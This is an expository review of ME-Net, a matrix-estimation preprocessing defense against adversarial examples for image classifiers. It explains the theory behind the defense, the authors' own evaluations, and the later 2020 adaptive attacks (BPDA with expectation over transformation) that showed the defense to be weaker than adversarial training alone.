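# ME-Net: a matrix-estimation preprocessing defense against adversarial examples

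## How ME-Net works and what matrix theory promises

ME-Net is a method for protecting image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the classifier get them wrong. It deletes random pixels from an image, rebuilds the image with matrix estimation (a family of techniques for filling in incomplete tables of numbers) and gives the result to a neural network. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) presented the method in *ME-Net* at the International Conference on Machine Learning and reported that it beat adversarial training, the leading defense of the time, by about eight percentage points on a standard test. Two independent evaluations in 2020 found much lower accuracy than reported. In one of them, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that ME-Net combined with adversarial training did worse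 than adversarial training by itself.

The paper's case for ME-Net rests partly on theorems about recovering damaged matrices. Readers can check what those theorems cover before looking at any attack.

### Attacks, defenses and hidden gradients

A classifier takes in an image as a list of pixel values, here between 0 and 1, and returns a score for each class. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the wrong answer. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to make the loss large. To keep the change hard to see, researchers set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change. In the tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, the budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

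The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The attack keeps only the gradient's sign, moves each pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies $\Pi$, which clips any pixel that has changed by more than the budget allows back to the limit. It repeats this for a few steps to a thousand.

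Adversarial training turns the attack into a teaching tool. Instead of minimizing the loss on clean images, it minimizes the loss on the worst perturbed version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

PGD approximates the inner maximum. With this method, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 46% of test images correctly under their strongest attack. This share, the network's robust accuracy, is always an upper estimate because a stronger attack may lower it.

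How strong an attack can be depends on what the attacker knows. A black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defense. If the defense uses random numbers, the white-box attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn.

PGD needs a useful gradient, and a defense can remove it without making the classifier any harder to fool. This is called gradient masking. For example, if a program rounds every pixel to one of a few levels before the image reaches the network, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Adversarial examples still exist, but PGD has no gradient to follow towards them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from a single conference and found that seven relied on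 gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

They also described the forms obfuscated gradients take. Gradients are "shattered" when some step of the defense has no usable derivative, and "stochastic" when the defense makes random choices, so a gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. ME-Net can have both problems because its reconstruction step blocks the gradient and its mask is random. The ME-Net paper recognizes the first problem and tests the defense with BPDA, a technique that substitutes a differentiable function for the step that blocks the gradient.

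### The algorithm

A computer stores a CIFAR-10 photograph as three grids of 32 by 32 numbers, one each for red, green and blue. ME-Net lays the three side by side to make one matrix of 32 rows and 96 columns. The color channels of a photograph resemble each other closely, and reconstructing them together can make use of that similarity.

ME-Net then masks the matrix, keeping each of its 3,072 entries with probability p and setting the rest to zero. Because the mask acts on the wide matrix, a pixel can lose its red value and keep its blue one. During training, ME-Net draws ten masks for every image, with values of p spaced evenly over a range such as 0.4 to 0.6. A matrix-estimation routine fills in each masked matrix, and the network trains on all ten reconstructions with the original label.

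The procedure described so far is pure ME-Net, which trains without adversarial examples. The adversarially trained version also runs PGD during training. According to Tramèr and colleagues, it draws a new mask and computes a new reconstruction at every PGD step, instead of using the ten prepared beforehand.

At test time, ME-Net draws one mask using the average of the training probabilities (0.5 for the range above), reconstructs the image once, and classifies the result. A photograph submitted twice gets a different mask each time, so ME-Net may classify it differently.

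Yang and colleagues acknowledged that choosing the range of keep probabilities involves a trade-off. When p is near 1, the reconstruction preserves the image accurately but also preserves the attack. When p is low, the mask destroys more of both, and accuracy on clean images drops. The researchers had another reason for making ten versions of each image: earlier theoretical work had argued that robust training needs far more data than ordinary training, and masks are an easy way to create variations.

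### Three ways to fill in a matrix

Missing entries can be recovered only if the matrix has some regularity, usually assumed to be low rank. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. A picture of vertical stripes has rank 1, since every row repeats the first.

Any matrix $M$ can be written as a sum of rank-1 layers,

$$M = \sum_k \sigma_k \, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

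where $u_k$ is a pattern running down the columns, $v_k$ a pattern running along the rows, and the singular value $\sigma_k \ge 0$ the strength of the layer. The patterns have unit length and are perpendicular to each other. The rank equals the number of nonzero singular values. A photograph never has exactly low rank, but a few strong layers may carry most of it.

Universal singular value thresholding, or USVT, is the fastest of the three methods that ME-Net's authors tried. Chatterjee (2012), in *Matrix estimation by Universal Singular Value Thresholding*, laid it out as a short recipe:

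1. Put zeros in the missing entries and compute the singular values.
2. Throw away every layer whose singular value is below $(2+\eta)\sqrt{n\hat p}$, where $n$ is the longer side of the matrix, $\hat p$ the fraction of entries that survived and $\eta$ a small positive constant.
3. Add up the remaining layers and divide by $\hat p$, to make up for the zeros.
4. Clip any value that falls outside the permitted range.

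The threshold assumes entries between −1 and 1, so data outside that range must first be shifted and scaled. Chatterjee proved that the average error of this estimate is within a constant factor of the best that any method can achieve. But he did not consider the procedure ready to use as it stood, partly because a constant factor can matter a lot in practice.

Nuclear-norm minimization goes about it differently. The nuclear norm $\|Z\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $Z$, and making it small favors matrices with few strong layers. The method looks for

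$$\min_{Z} \|Z\|_* \quad \text{such that } Z_{ij} \approx X_{ij} \text{ for every surviving entry}$$

Emmanuel Candès and Benjamin Recht made this the standard approach to matrix completion with *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (2008). Soft-Impute speeds it up by turning the constraint into a penalty:

$$\min_{Z} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{surviving}} (Z_{ij} - X_{ij})^2 + \lambda \|Z\|_*$$

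A larger λ gives a simpler matrix that fits the surviving pixels less closely.

Most results in the ME-Net paper use nuclear-norm minimization, but the released code uses USVT by default. Computing time is a good reason for that default. Tramèr and colleagues measured about one second per image for the nuclear-norm version and estimated that adversarial training with it would take around ten years of processor time.

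### The authors' argument

Yang and colleagues treated an attacked image as the sum of the scene's true structure, the attacker's noise, and ordinary camera noise. Their case for ME-Net needs four premises: adversarial noise works through a delicate arrangement of pixel changes, randomly deleting pixels destroys that arrangement, images are close to low rank, and matrix estimation can restore a nearly low-rank image with missing pixels. If all four hold, ME-Net recovers the image without the attack.

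The ME-Net paper supports the claim about images with measurements on four datasets. For the vast majority of CIFAR-10 images, fewer than 5 of a possible 32 singular values capture 90% of the energy, meaning the sum of the squared singular values. The same holds for MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers). Tiny-ImageNet images, which are 64 pixels wide, need around 10.

Only the claim about restoration relies on theorems, and those theorems have conditions. One is that the content of the matrix must be spread out. Chen and Chi's survey *Harnessing Structures in Big Data via Guaranteed Low-Rank Matrix Estimation* (2018), which Yang and colleagues cite for their guarantees, notes that no method can recover a low-rank matrix that is also sparse. If all the content is in one row, a random mask deletes parts of it that can't be recovered from the rest of the matrix.

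The more serious condition is that the entries of the noisy matrix must be independent and each must equal the true value on average. Chatterjee's theorem assumes this, and Yang and colleagues state the same assumptions when they introduce matrix estimation. Camera noise roughly meets both assumptions, but an attacker's noise meets neither, because the attacker chooses all the pixel changes together to push in a particular direction.

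Write $M$ for the clean image, $\Delta$ for the perturbation and $B$ for the mask, a matrix of ones and zeros. After masking and division by p, the average over all masks is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{p}\, B \circ (M + \Delta)\right] = M + \Delta$$

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The right-hand side is the attacked image. Applied to an attacked image, then, the theorem does give a guarantee, but it is a guarantee of getting close to the attacked image. Whatever part of $\Delta$ lies along the singular directions that the method keeps will survive.

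### A gray image with numbers

For example, a 32 by 96 matrix in which every entry is 0.5 represents a plain gray picture. Its only nonzero singular value is 0.5 × √(32 × 96), or about 27.7. Masking the matrix at p = 0.5 and dividing by p makes each entry 0 or 1 with equal chance, which is the gray picture plus random noise of ±0.5.

Random matrix theory gives the strength of the mask noise. According to *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010), the singular values of an N by n matrix of independent random entries with unit variance run from about √N − √n to about √N + √n. For noise of ±0.5 on a 32 by 96 matrix, the range is roughly 2.1 to 7.7. A perturbation within the budget cannot have a singular value above 8/255 × √(32 × 96), about 1.74, which is below the entire range for the noise. It reaches that maximum only if every entry moves by the full amount in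 one coherent pattern.

Where should the threshold go? Anything above 7.7 clears out the mask noise, and it also clears out every real feature of a picture that is weaker than 7.7. Consider a photograph with the same total energy as the gray image, and suppose four layers carry 90% of it. If the rest is spread evenly over the other 28 layers, each has a singular value of about 1.7. That is fine detail of just the same strength as the largest perturbation, so no threshold can separate the two. A threshold low enough to save the detail lets in all of the mask noise and the perturbation with it. (Tramèr and colleagues later found that for CIFAR-10 images the output of ME-Net's USVT step is roughly the masked image itself.)

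A high threshold doesn't reliably remove the attack either. Brightening the whole gray picture by 8/255 raises its one nonzero singular value from 27.7 to about 29.5, and USVT keeps the entire change because it lies exactly along the direction that USVT retains. Uniform brightening is unlikely to fool a classifier, but a real photograph gives an attacker much more room. If USVT keeps four layers, the perturbations that survive form, to a first approximation, a space of 4 × (32 + 96 − 4) = 496 dimensions out of 3,072.

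Chatterjee's recipe for USVT would put the threshold at about 13.9 on this scale, which would remove even more detail than in this example. It would also shift pixel values so that mid-gray becomes zero, which would eliminate the mask noise in this particular image. Images with light and dark areas would still have mask noise, in proportion to their contrast.

### Guarantees against chosen noise

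One kind of theorem does allow for an attacker. Candès and Plan (2009), in *Matrix Completion with Noise*, proved an error bound for nuclear-norm minimization that holds for any noise of limited total size, including noise chosen to do harm. With ME-Net's numbers (a 32 by 96 matrix, p = 0.5, every surviving entry off by 8/255), the bound allows a total error of about 65, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. A completely white image has a size of 55 on the same measure, so the bound is valid but too loose to be informative.

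Krahmer and Stöger (2019) showed in *On the convex geometry of blind deconvolution and matrix completion* that the growth of such bounds with matrix size comes from the problem itself rather than from weak proofs. They found that this growth occurs only at very small noise levels, but they proved the better bound for larger noise for blind deconvolution, a related problem.

Candès and Plan also derived the error of an ideal method that gets the true matrix's singular directions from an oracle. Against the worst noise, its error is about the size of the surviving noise divided by √p. Masking also shrinks the perturbation by a factor of √p, so the two factors cancel and the error is near 1.74, the full size of the original perturbation. Low rank therefore hardly helps in the worst case. It helps a great deal against random noise of the same size per pixel, where the error would be about 1.0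 for an image of rank 4 and 0.5 for one of rank 1.

Nuclear-norm minimization has difficulty removing the perturbation because its constraint requires the output to match the surviving pixels, which are themselves perturbed.

The remaining claim is that adversarial noise is fragile. Yang and colleagues described its structure as more local than that of images, but later measurements point the other way. In *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack*, Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (2024) found that PGD perturbations are close to low rank. They then built an attack restricted to 10% of full rank, which is about rank 3 per color channel on CIFAR-10. It reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 8%, compared with 1.8% for ordinary PGD with the same total squared change. A few broad patterns can therefore cause most of the accuracy loss, at least in a network with no defense.

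Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, reached a similar conclusion on larger images, where about 70% of the relative changes in singular values were close to zero. Their paper also includes a proof, but it is less relevant to ME-Net than it seems. It shows that the perturbation, written as a long vector, lies in a space with no more dimensions than there are classes, but such a vector can still have full rank when reshaped into an image. Even a low-rank perturbation need not share its directions with the image it is added to. *SRAP* (2026), which studies perturbations that protect photographs from face-swapping software, cautions that the optimal thresholds known from theory assume a low-rank signal in white noise, and that nobody has shown that adversarial perturbations follow that model.

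The ME-Net paper illustrates what happens to the noise by reconstructing a clean Tiny-ImageNet photograph and an attacked copy, then subtracting one from the other. A difference remained, but it had moved from a scatter over the whole frame onto the main shapes of the image. The paper treats this as a good sign because people also look at the main shapes. The same result would be equally expected if the perturbation survives along the directions that the reconstruction keeps.

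ME-Net could still work for reasons that have little to do with recovery. The attacker cannot know which mask the defense will draw, and a perturbation tuned to one set of surviving pixels may fail on another, so an attack has to work across many masks. Training on heavily degraded images may also lead the network to rely on broad features that small changes disturb less. Both ideas are plausible, but no recovery theorem covers either, so their effect has to be measured experimentally.

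## The authors' own tests

Yang and colleagues ran most of their tests on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget. Without adversarial training, ME-Net kept more than 87% accuracy in each of their main black-box tests, but white-box attacks brought it down to about 41%. The adversarially trained version kept about 53%, compared with 45% for adversarial training alone. Their claim that ME-Net beats the leading defense depends on that gap.

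### Black-box attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a separate copy of the network, makes adversarial examples for the copy and tries them on the original. Pure ME-Net was 91.8% accurate under a seven-step PGD transfer attack, compared with 94.9% on clean images. An undefended network scored 7.6% under the same attack. An adversarially trained one scored 64.2%, but adversarial training had already lowered its accuracy on clean images to 79.4%.

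A good score against transferred examples can mean that a defense is robust, or only that its weak points differ from those of the copy used to make the examples. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes a clear case of the second. A denoising defense for ImageNet photographs kept 75% accuracy against transferred examples but fell to 0% when PGD attacked the denoiser and classifier together. ME-Net has a similar gap. The model that kept 91.3% accuracy under 40 steps of transferred PGD kept 26.8% under a 40-step white-box attack.

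The other two black-box attacks query the defended model itself. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary attack, which needs only the predicted class. It starts from random noise that the model misclassifies and takes small random steps toward the photograph, keeping a step only if the answer is still wrong, so the search follows the boundary between right and wrong answers.

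ME-Net's answers are least stable near that border. Every query gets a new mask, so the attack may accept a step because of one lucky draw and continue from an image that ME-Net usually gets right. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, found that attacks of this type cope poorly with randomness, although Brendel and colleagues had hoped they would cope well. On MNIST, changing one answer in 20 at random made the perturbations found by HopSkipJump, a more efficient relative of the Boundary attack, nearly four times as large. The Boundary attack had similar trouble. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then built a version of HopSkipJump that estimates the noise and adjusts its number of queries. Against this version, several randomized defenses, not including ME-Net, gave almost no more protection than the underlying network alone.

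Pure ME-Net kept 87.4% accuracy under the Boundary attack. Yang and colleagues ran the attack for 1,000 steps, enough to bring an undefended network down to 3.5%, so a short run alone probably doesn't explain the score. But the attack minimizes the total squared change to the image, which is a poor match for a limit on how much each pixel can change.

SPSA, which Uesato and colleagues turned into an attack on neural networks, uses the model's class scores to estimate a gradient:

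$$g = \frac{f(x+\delta v) - f(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\, v$$

Here $f$ is the margin by which the correct class leads, $v$ is a random pattern of +1s and −1s over the pixels, and $\delta$ is the size of the probe. The attack averages many such estimates and moves the image to shrink the margin. ME-Net draws a new mask for each of the two evaluations, so the difference in the numerator mixes the effect of the probe with the effect of changing masks. When $\delta$ is small, the effect of changing masks can easily be the larger of the two.

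A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and Yang and colleagues used a batch of 2,048 patterns. I calculate roughly that, if the model is deterministic, averaging over that batch gives an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.63 (1 would be perfect alignment, 0 none). If the masks change the difference ten times as much as the probe does, the cosine falls to about 0.08, so the attack can still make progress, but slowly.

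*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) theoretically analyzes a defense that adds fresh random noise to every query. How much the defense slows an attacker depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the size of the attacker's probe. When the two were equal, an attack much like SPSA almost never failed. An attacker facing ME-Net should therefore try larger probes, but Yang and colleagues only enlarged SPSA's batch and left its other settings, including the probe size, unchanged.

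Pure ME-Net kept 93.0% accuracy under SPSA, more than under transferred PGD. SPSA could query ME-Net directly, so its doing worse than examples made for a different network is a sign that its search was failing. Uesato and colleagues had described SPSA as suitable for noisy problems, but they did not use it on the randomized defense in their own study. They instead followed gradients of the loss averaged over the defense's random choices, and accuracy fell from 36% to 1%.

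### How BPDA works

A white-box attacker wants the gradient of the whole system, $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the masking and reconstruction and $f$ now stands for the network's loss. Because the reconstruction step blocks that gradient, BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) runs the real preprocessing on the way forward and puts a differentiable stand-in in its place on the way back. If $g(x)$ is close to $x$, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

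$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The attacker reconstructs the image, computes the gradient of the loss at the reconstruction, and applies that gradient to the pixels of the original image. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

Athalye and colleagues introduced BPDA in 2018 and used it against several preprocessing defenses. Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a string of bits, fell to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. PixelDefend, which cleans up images with a generative model, fell to 9%. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 30%, less than adversarial training alone.

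ME-Net's closest forerunner was also on their list. It drops random pixels and fills them in by total variance minimization, which favors smooth images. Because this defense is both random and non-differentiable, Athalye and colleagues combined BPDA with averaging over the random choices, and accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0%. Yang and colleagues used BPDA on ME-Net without the averaging. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review from November 2019, considered BPDA an appropriate test for ME-Net but suggested also trying BPDA with averaging.

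### White-box results

After 1,000 steps of PGD with BPDA, pure ME-Net kept 40.8% accuracy. Yang and colleagues also trained their own CIFAR-10 version of total variance minimization, and 100 steps of BPDA reduced its accuracy to 0.4%. This counts in ME-Net's favor because the two defenses are similar and the attacks are of the same kind.

The adversarially trained version of ME-Net kept 52.8% accuracy on a ResNet-18 network, against 45.0% for adversarial training alone. On the larger WideResNet, it kept 55.1% against 46.8%. The choice of matrix-estimation method made little difference, with accuracy of 51.9% for USVT, 52.3% for Soft-Impute and 52.8% for nuclear-norm minimization. The number of masks per training image mattered more. Using one mask instead of ten lowered accuracy to 47.4%, which removed most of the lead over adversarial training alone.

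The results also depend heavily on the length of the attack. Between 7 and 1,000 steps, the accuracy of adversarially trained ME-Net on ResNet-18 dropped from 68.2% to 52.8%, while the accuracy of adversarial training alone dropped only from 47.2% to 45.0%. ME-Net's 21-point lead at seven steps was measured at the same attack length used in its training. Its accuracy had nearly leveled off by 1,000 steps, which Yang and colleagues took as convergence, but this shows only that this particular attack had stopped improving. An attack with better gradients could reduce accuracy further.

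On other datasets, the best adversarially trained ME-Net models kept 91.0% accuracy under attack on MNIST (with a budget of 0.3), 69.4% on SVHN and 28.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. Adversarial training alone kept 91.6%, 47.1% and 22.1%. Yang and colleagues credited the large gain on SVHN to the very low rank of its images. They also described ME-Net as consistently better on SVHN, but it scored below adversarial training with two of the four ranges of keep probability they tried (34.3% for 0.8 to 1 and 46.5% for 0.6 to 0.8).

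### Scores from different models

The best black-box and white-box scores for pure ME-Net come from different models. In the main text, Yang and colleagues said that they were reporting results for keep probabilities from 0.8 to 1. The black-box scores do come from that model, but the 40.8% cannot, because the same model had already fallen to 23.5% after 100 steps of BPDA. Their appendix gives the full CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18:

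| Keep probability | Pure: clean images | Pure: transferred PGD, 40 steps | Pure: BPDA, 100 steps | Adversarially trained: BPDA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 94.9% | 91.3% | 23.5% | 47.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 92.1% | 81.8% | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 89.2% | 70.9% | 41.6% | 52.8% |

The 91% in the black-box column and the 41% in the white-box column come from different rows, so anyone using ME-Net has to choose between them.

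The paper's comparison of matrix-estimation methods puts results from different models in the same row. For nuclear-norm minimization, it lists 94.8% accuracy on clean images, 91.0% under a black-box attack and 52.8% under a white-box attack. The first two figures come from a model without adversarial training and the third from an adversarially trained one, whose clean accuracy is 85.0% according to the appendix. A reader who sees only that row would think that ME-Net gives up no clean accuracy for its robustness.

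White-box accuracy rises as ME-Net drops more pixels. This fits the authors' view that masking breaks up the attack, but masking also makes the attacker's gradient noisier. A pixel kept by the mask used to compute the gradient has a 90% chance of being kept by the next mask when p is 0.9, but only a 50% chance when p is 0.5. Either effect would produce the same rise under BPDA with one mask per step, so the result doesn't show which is responsible.

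The transfer results fit the authors' explanation less well. If dropping more pixels destroys more of a perturbation, it should help against transferred perturbations too. But the model with p from 0.4 to 0.6, which drops more pixels, lost 18.3 points to 40-step transferred PGD, while the model with p from 0.8 to 1 lost 3.6. The comparison isn't clean, because the two networks also trained on differently degraded images.

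Some common symptoms of gradient masking are absent. Athalye and colleagues warned researchers to be suspicious when black-box attacks beat white-box ones, or when a single large step beats many small ones. Against ME-Net, BPDA beat every black-box attack, and more steps made it stronger. These checks are good at catching a useless gradient, but ME-Net's gradient was useful, though noisy. An attack that uses such a gradient can pass the checks and still be much weaker than the best attack.

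### Two adaptive attacks

Yang and colleagues also designed two attacks specifically for ME-Net. The approximate input attack runs the image through ME-Net's preprocessing, then uses BPDA to find a perturbation for the reconstructed image. According to Tramèr and colleagues, it then adds that perturbation to the original image. The projected BPDA attack is meant to target the global structure that ME-Net preserves, so it keeps only the part of the BPDA gradient that lies along the image's strongest singular directions.

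| Attack, 1,000 steps | Pure ME-Net | Adversarially trained ME-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BPDA | 40.8% | 52.8% |
| Approximate input | 41.5% | 62.5% |
| Projected BPDA | 64.9% | 74.7% |

Yang and colleagues concluded that ME-Net is robust to adaptive attacks. But the model stayed more accurate under both of their adaptive attacks than under the general-purpose attack that these attacks were meant to improve on. Both were poor attacks, so their failure is not evidence that the defense is strong.

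Both attacks were weak, partly because neither does anything about the random mask. A perturbation designed for one reconstruction may not work on the reconstruction from the next mask. Projection only takes options away from the attacker, because plain BPDA can already search every perturbation that the projected version can reach. This restriction would barely weaken the attack if ME-Net removed everything outside the strongest directions, but nuclear-norm minimization also lets through other parts of the perturbation, which the projected attack discards.

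### Random restarts

PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and a different start can lead to a different result. With n restarts, an evaluator runs the whole attack n times and counts an image as correct only if the model survives every run. Yang and colleagues tried this in an appendix with 100-step attacks. At a step size of 2/255, the results were as follows, with the single run taken from their main white-box test:

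| Runs per image | Adversarially trained ME-Net | Adversarial training alone | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.5% | 45.1% | 8.4 points |
| 10 | 48.7% | 43.4% | 5.3 points |
| 20 | 47.2% | 42.7% | 4.5 points |
| 50 | 44.8% | 41.7% | 3.1 points |

More than half of the lead disappeared, and ME-Net was still losing accuracy faster than its rival when the test stopped.

Yang and colleagues replied, reasonably, that the success rule is hard on a model that relies on randomness. If 2% of masks cause ME-Net to misclassify an image, it will make at least one mistake in 50 tries about 64% of the time, even if the attack contributes nothing. Some of the lost accuracy must therefore come from unlucky masks and not from better perturbations. Their voting experiment supports this. When ME-Net classified each image under ten masks and took the majority answer, its accuracy under the 1,000-step attack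 rose from 52.8% to 54.2%. Still, an attacker who can submit an image many times also benefits from unlucky masks. They suggested that restarts during training could reduce the problem but considered the extra computation hardly worthwhile.

Restarts also don't reduce the noise in the gradient. PGD computes each step from a single mask in every run, so 50 restarts produce 50 noisy searches. Averaging the gradient over many masks before each step makes the step more accurate.

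For example, suppose the gradient for one pixel averages 0.2 over all masks but varies from mask to mask with a standard deviation of 1. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. It gets that sign right about 58% of the time with one mask and about 90% of the time when it averages the gradient over 40 masks.

Running the attack for longer does not make up the difference, because clipping at the perturbation limit keeps discarding progress. With steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, a pixel that moves the right way 58% of the time ends up, on average, less than 4/255 in the useful direction, however many steps the attack takes. At 90%, it ends up close to the full 8/255.

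## Independent attacks on ME-Net

Both independent evaluations in 2020 attacked ME-Net with gradients averaged over many random masks. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack specifically for ME-Net. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a standard set of attacks on ME-Net and dozens of other models. In both evaluations, ME-Net with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone.

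### Why ME-Net looked suspicious

Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). They chose defenses that each illustrated a different idea, and when two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they included only one. They published results for every defense they initially selected, so they did not leave out the ones they couldn't beat.

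Tramèr and colleagues thought ME-Net resembled earlier defenses that randomly altered an image before classifying it, which adaptive attacks had already broken. Yet Yang and colleagues had tested ME-Net thoroughly and concluded that it was sound. If ME-Net was also weak, Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know why the same kinds of attack had not revealed this in the earlier tests.

They mainly suspected that the 2019 attacks had mishandled the random mask. They thought BPDA was a reasonable choice, but the attacks had computed each gradient from a single mask. They also thought BPDA's differentiable stand-in covered too much of the preprocessing. Masking multiplies each pixel value by one or zero, so it has an exact derivative, and an attacker needs a stand-in only for the reconstruction. They also considered attacks that estimate gradients from class scores and average over masks, but reported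 no results for them.

Tramèr and colleagues ran their tests on CIFAR-10 with the original perturbation budget of 8/255. They used the ME-Net team's code and two USVT models from the team, one adversarially trained and the other not.

They first repeated the 2019 attack with 200 steps of PGD, which left the pure model with 35% accuracy and the adversarially trained one with 50%. The second figure is close to the 51.9% that Yang and colleagues reported for adversarially trained USVT after 1,000 steps. Yang and colleagues published no white-box figure for pure USVT, but their pure nuclear-norm models had 23.5% to 41.6% accuracy after 100 steps, depending on the keep probability. Because the results match, any further drop comes from a better attack rather than a faulty copy of the defense.

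### Averaging over masks

Expectation over transformation, or EOT, is a way to get a useful gradient from a model that makes random choices. Researchers first proposed it for images that go through a random transformation before a network classifies them. Instead of raising the loss for one random draw, the attacker raises the average loss over all draws:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(f_r(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y)$$

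Here $r$ is the random choice (for ME-Net, the mask), $f_r$ is the model with that choice fixed, and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are independent draws of $r$. The equality lets the attacker average gradients instead of losses, and the approximation replaces the average over all possible masks with an average over $n$ sampled masks.

At each step, Tramèr and colleagues' attack on ME-Net draws 40 masks, reconstructs the current image once per mask, computes a BPDA gradient for each reconstruction, and uses the average gradient to update the pixels. Averaging largely cancels random errors in the individual gradients, but it does not remove any error that BPDA makes in the same direction every time.

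Take again the pixel whose gradient averages 0.2 and varies between masks with a standard deviation of 1. If the variation follows a bell curve, the average of n gradients has the right sign with probability $\Phi(0.2\sqrt{n})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, the pixel settles on average at these distances in the useful direction:

| Masks averaged per step | Steps in the right direction | Average position |
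|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 3.8/255 |
| 10 | 74% | 6.9/255 |
| 20 | 81% | 7.4/255 |
| 40 | 90% | 7.7/255 |

The pixel reaches these averages within a few dozen steps. With one mask per step, it spends about 29% of its time at the useful limit, compared with 88% when the attacker averages over 40 masks. A real network is more complicated because the gradient at one pixel changes as the other pixels change.

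Averaging had a large effect on both USVT models. Tramèr and colleagues then trained a pure nuclear-norm model and ran the same attack on it:

| Model | Highest accuracy reported in 2019 under BPDA, 1,000 steps | BPDA, one mask per step | BPDA, 40 masks per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure, USVT | not reported | 35% | 15% |
| Adversarially trained, USVT | 51.9% | 50% | 32% |
| Pure, nuclear norm | 40.8% | not run | 13% |
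| Adversarially trained, nuclear norm | 52.8% | not run | not run |

The empty cells in the last row matter because that row's 52.8% was the headline result for this network. Tramèr and colleagues had no trained copy of that model and could not make one because of the ten years of processor time required. There is little reason to expect it to hold up much better than the models they tested. The two reconstruction methods had scored within a point of each other in the ME-Net paper's own white-box tests, and the pure nuclear-norm model's accuracy fell slightly further than the pure USVT model's under the new attack.

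### Where the remaining accuracy came from

After their attack reduced the pure USVT model's accuracy to 15%, Tramèr and colleagues investigated why it wasn't more effective. They found that ME-Net's predictions were unstable. When they classified the same image several times, there was a non-negligible chance that an unlucky mask would cause a mistake. This instability hurts the defense, but it may also make reliable adversarial examples harder to find.

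They next checked BPDA's assumption that the preprocessing returns roughly the image it received. This assumption failed for USVT on CIFAR-10, where the output was roughly the masked image, with the holes still in it.

The released code may explain this. Yang and colleagues set svdprob, the parameter that controls USVT, to 0.8 by default. If that is the share of singular values to keep, as the name suggests, the program keeps about 25 of 32. That many can reproduce most of a masked image, including the holes left by masking. Chatterjee's threshold would usually remove far more singular values.

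Whatever the cause, this finding undermines the claim that ME-Net is robust because it recovers an image's global structure. The USVT version recovered very little of that structure but still scored nearly as well as the nuclear-norm minimization version in their tests.

If the output is close to the masked image, an attack might work better if it uses the exact derivative of the mask and applies BPDA only to the USVT step. Tramèr and colleagues tried this, and it worked slightly worse than the earlier attack. They gave no reason, but one possibility is that the exact derivative is zero for every pixel value the mask removes. At a keep probability of 0.5, each value would then get gradient information from only about 20 of the 40 masks, so the averaged gradient would be noisier.

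While looking for bugs in their own attack, they removed the preprocessing and attacked the base classifier alone, a ResNet-18 trained on masked and reconstructed images but not on adversarial examples. Their most surprising result was that they could not push its accuracy below 10%.

An accuracy of 10% is better than an ordinarily trained network usually achieves under attack, even though random guessing would score the same on a dataset with ten classes. The attacker picks the perturbation that makes the network wrong, so an ordinary network's accuracy usually falls to 0% or close to it. The gradients of the base classifier were also easy to interpret, which researchers had previously seen in adversarially trained networks. Tramèr and colleagues took both findings as support for one part of the original argument, that training on damaged images can teach a network somewhat more robust features.

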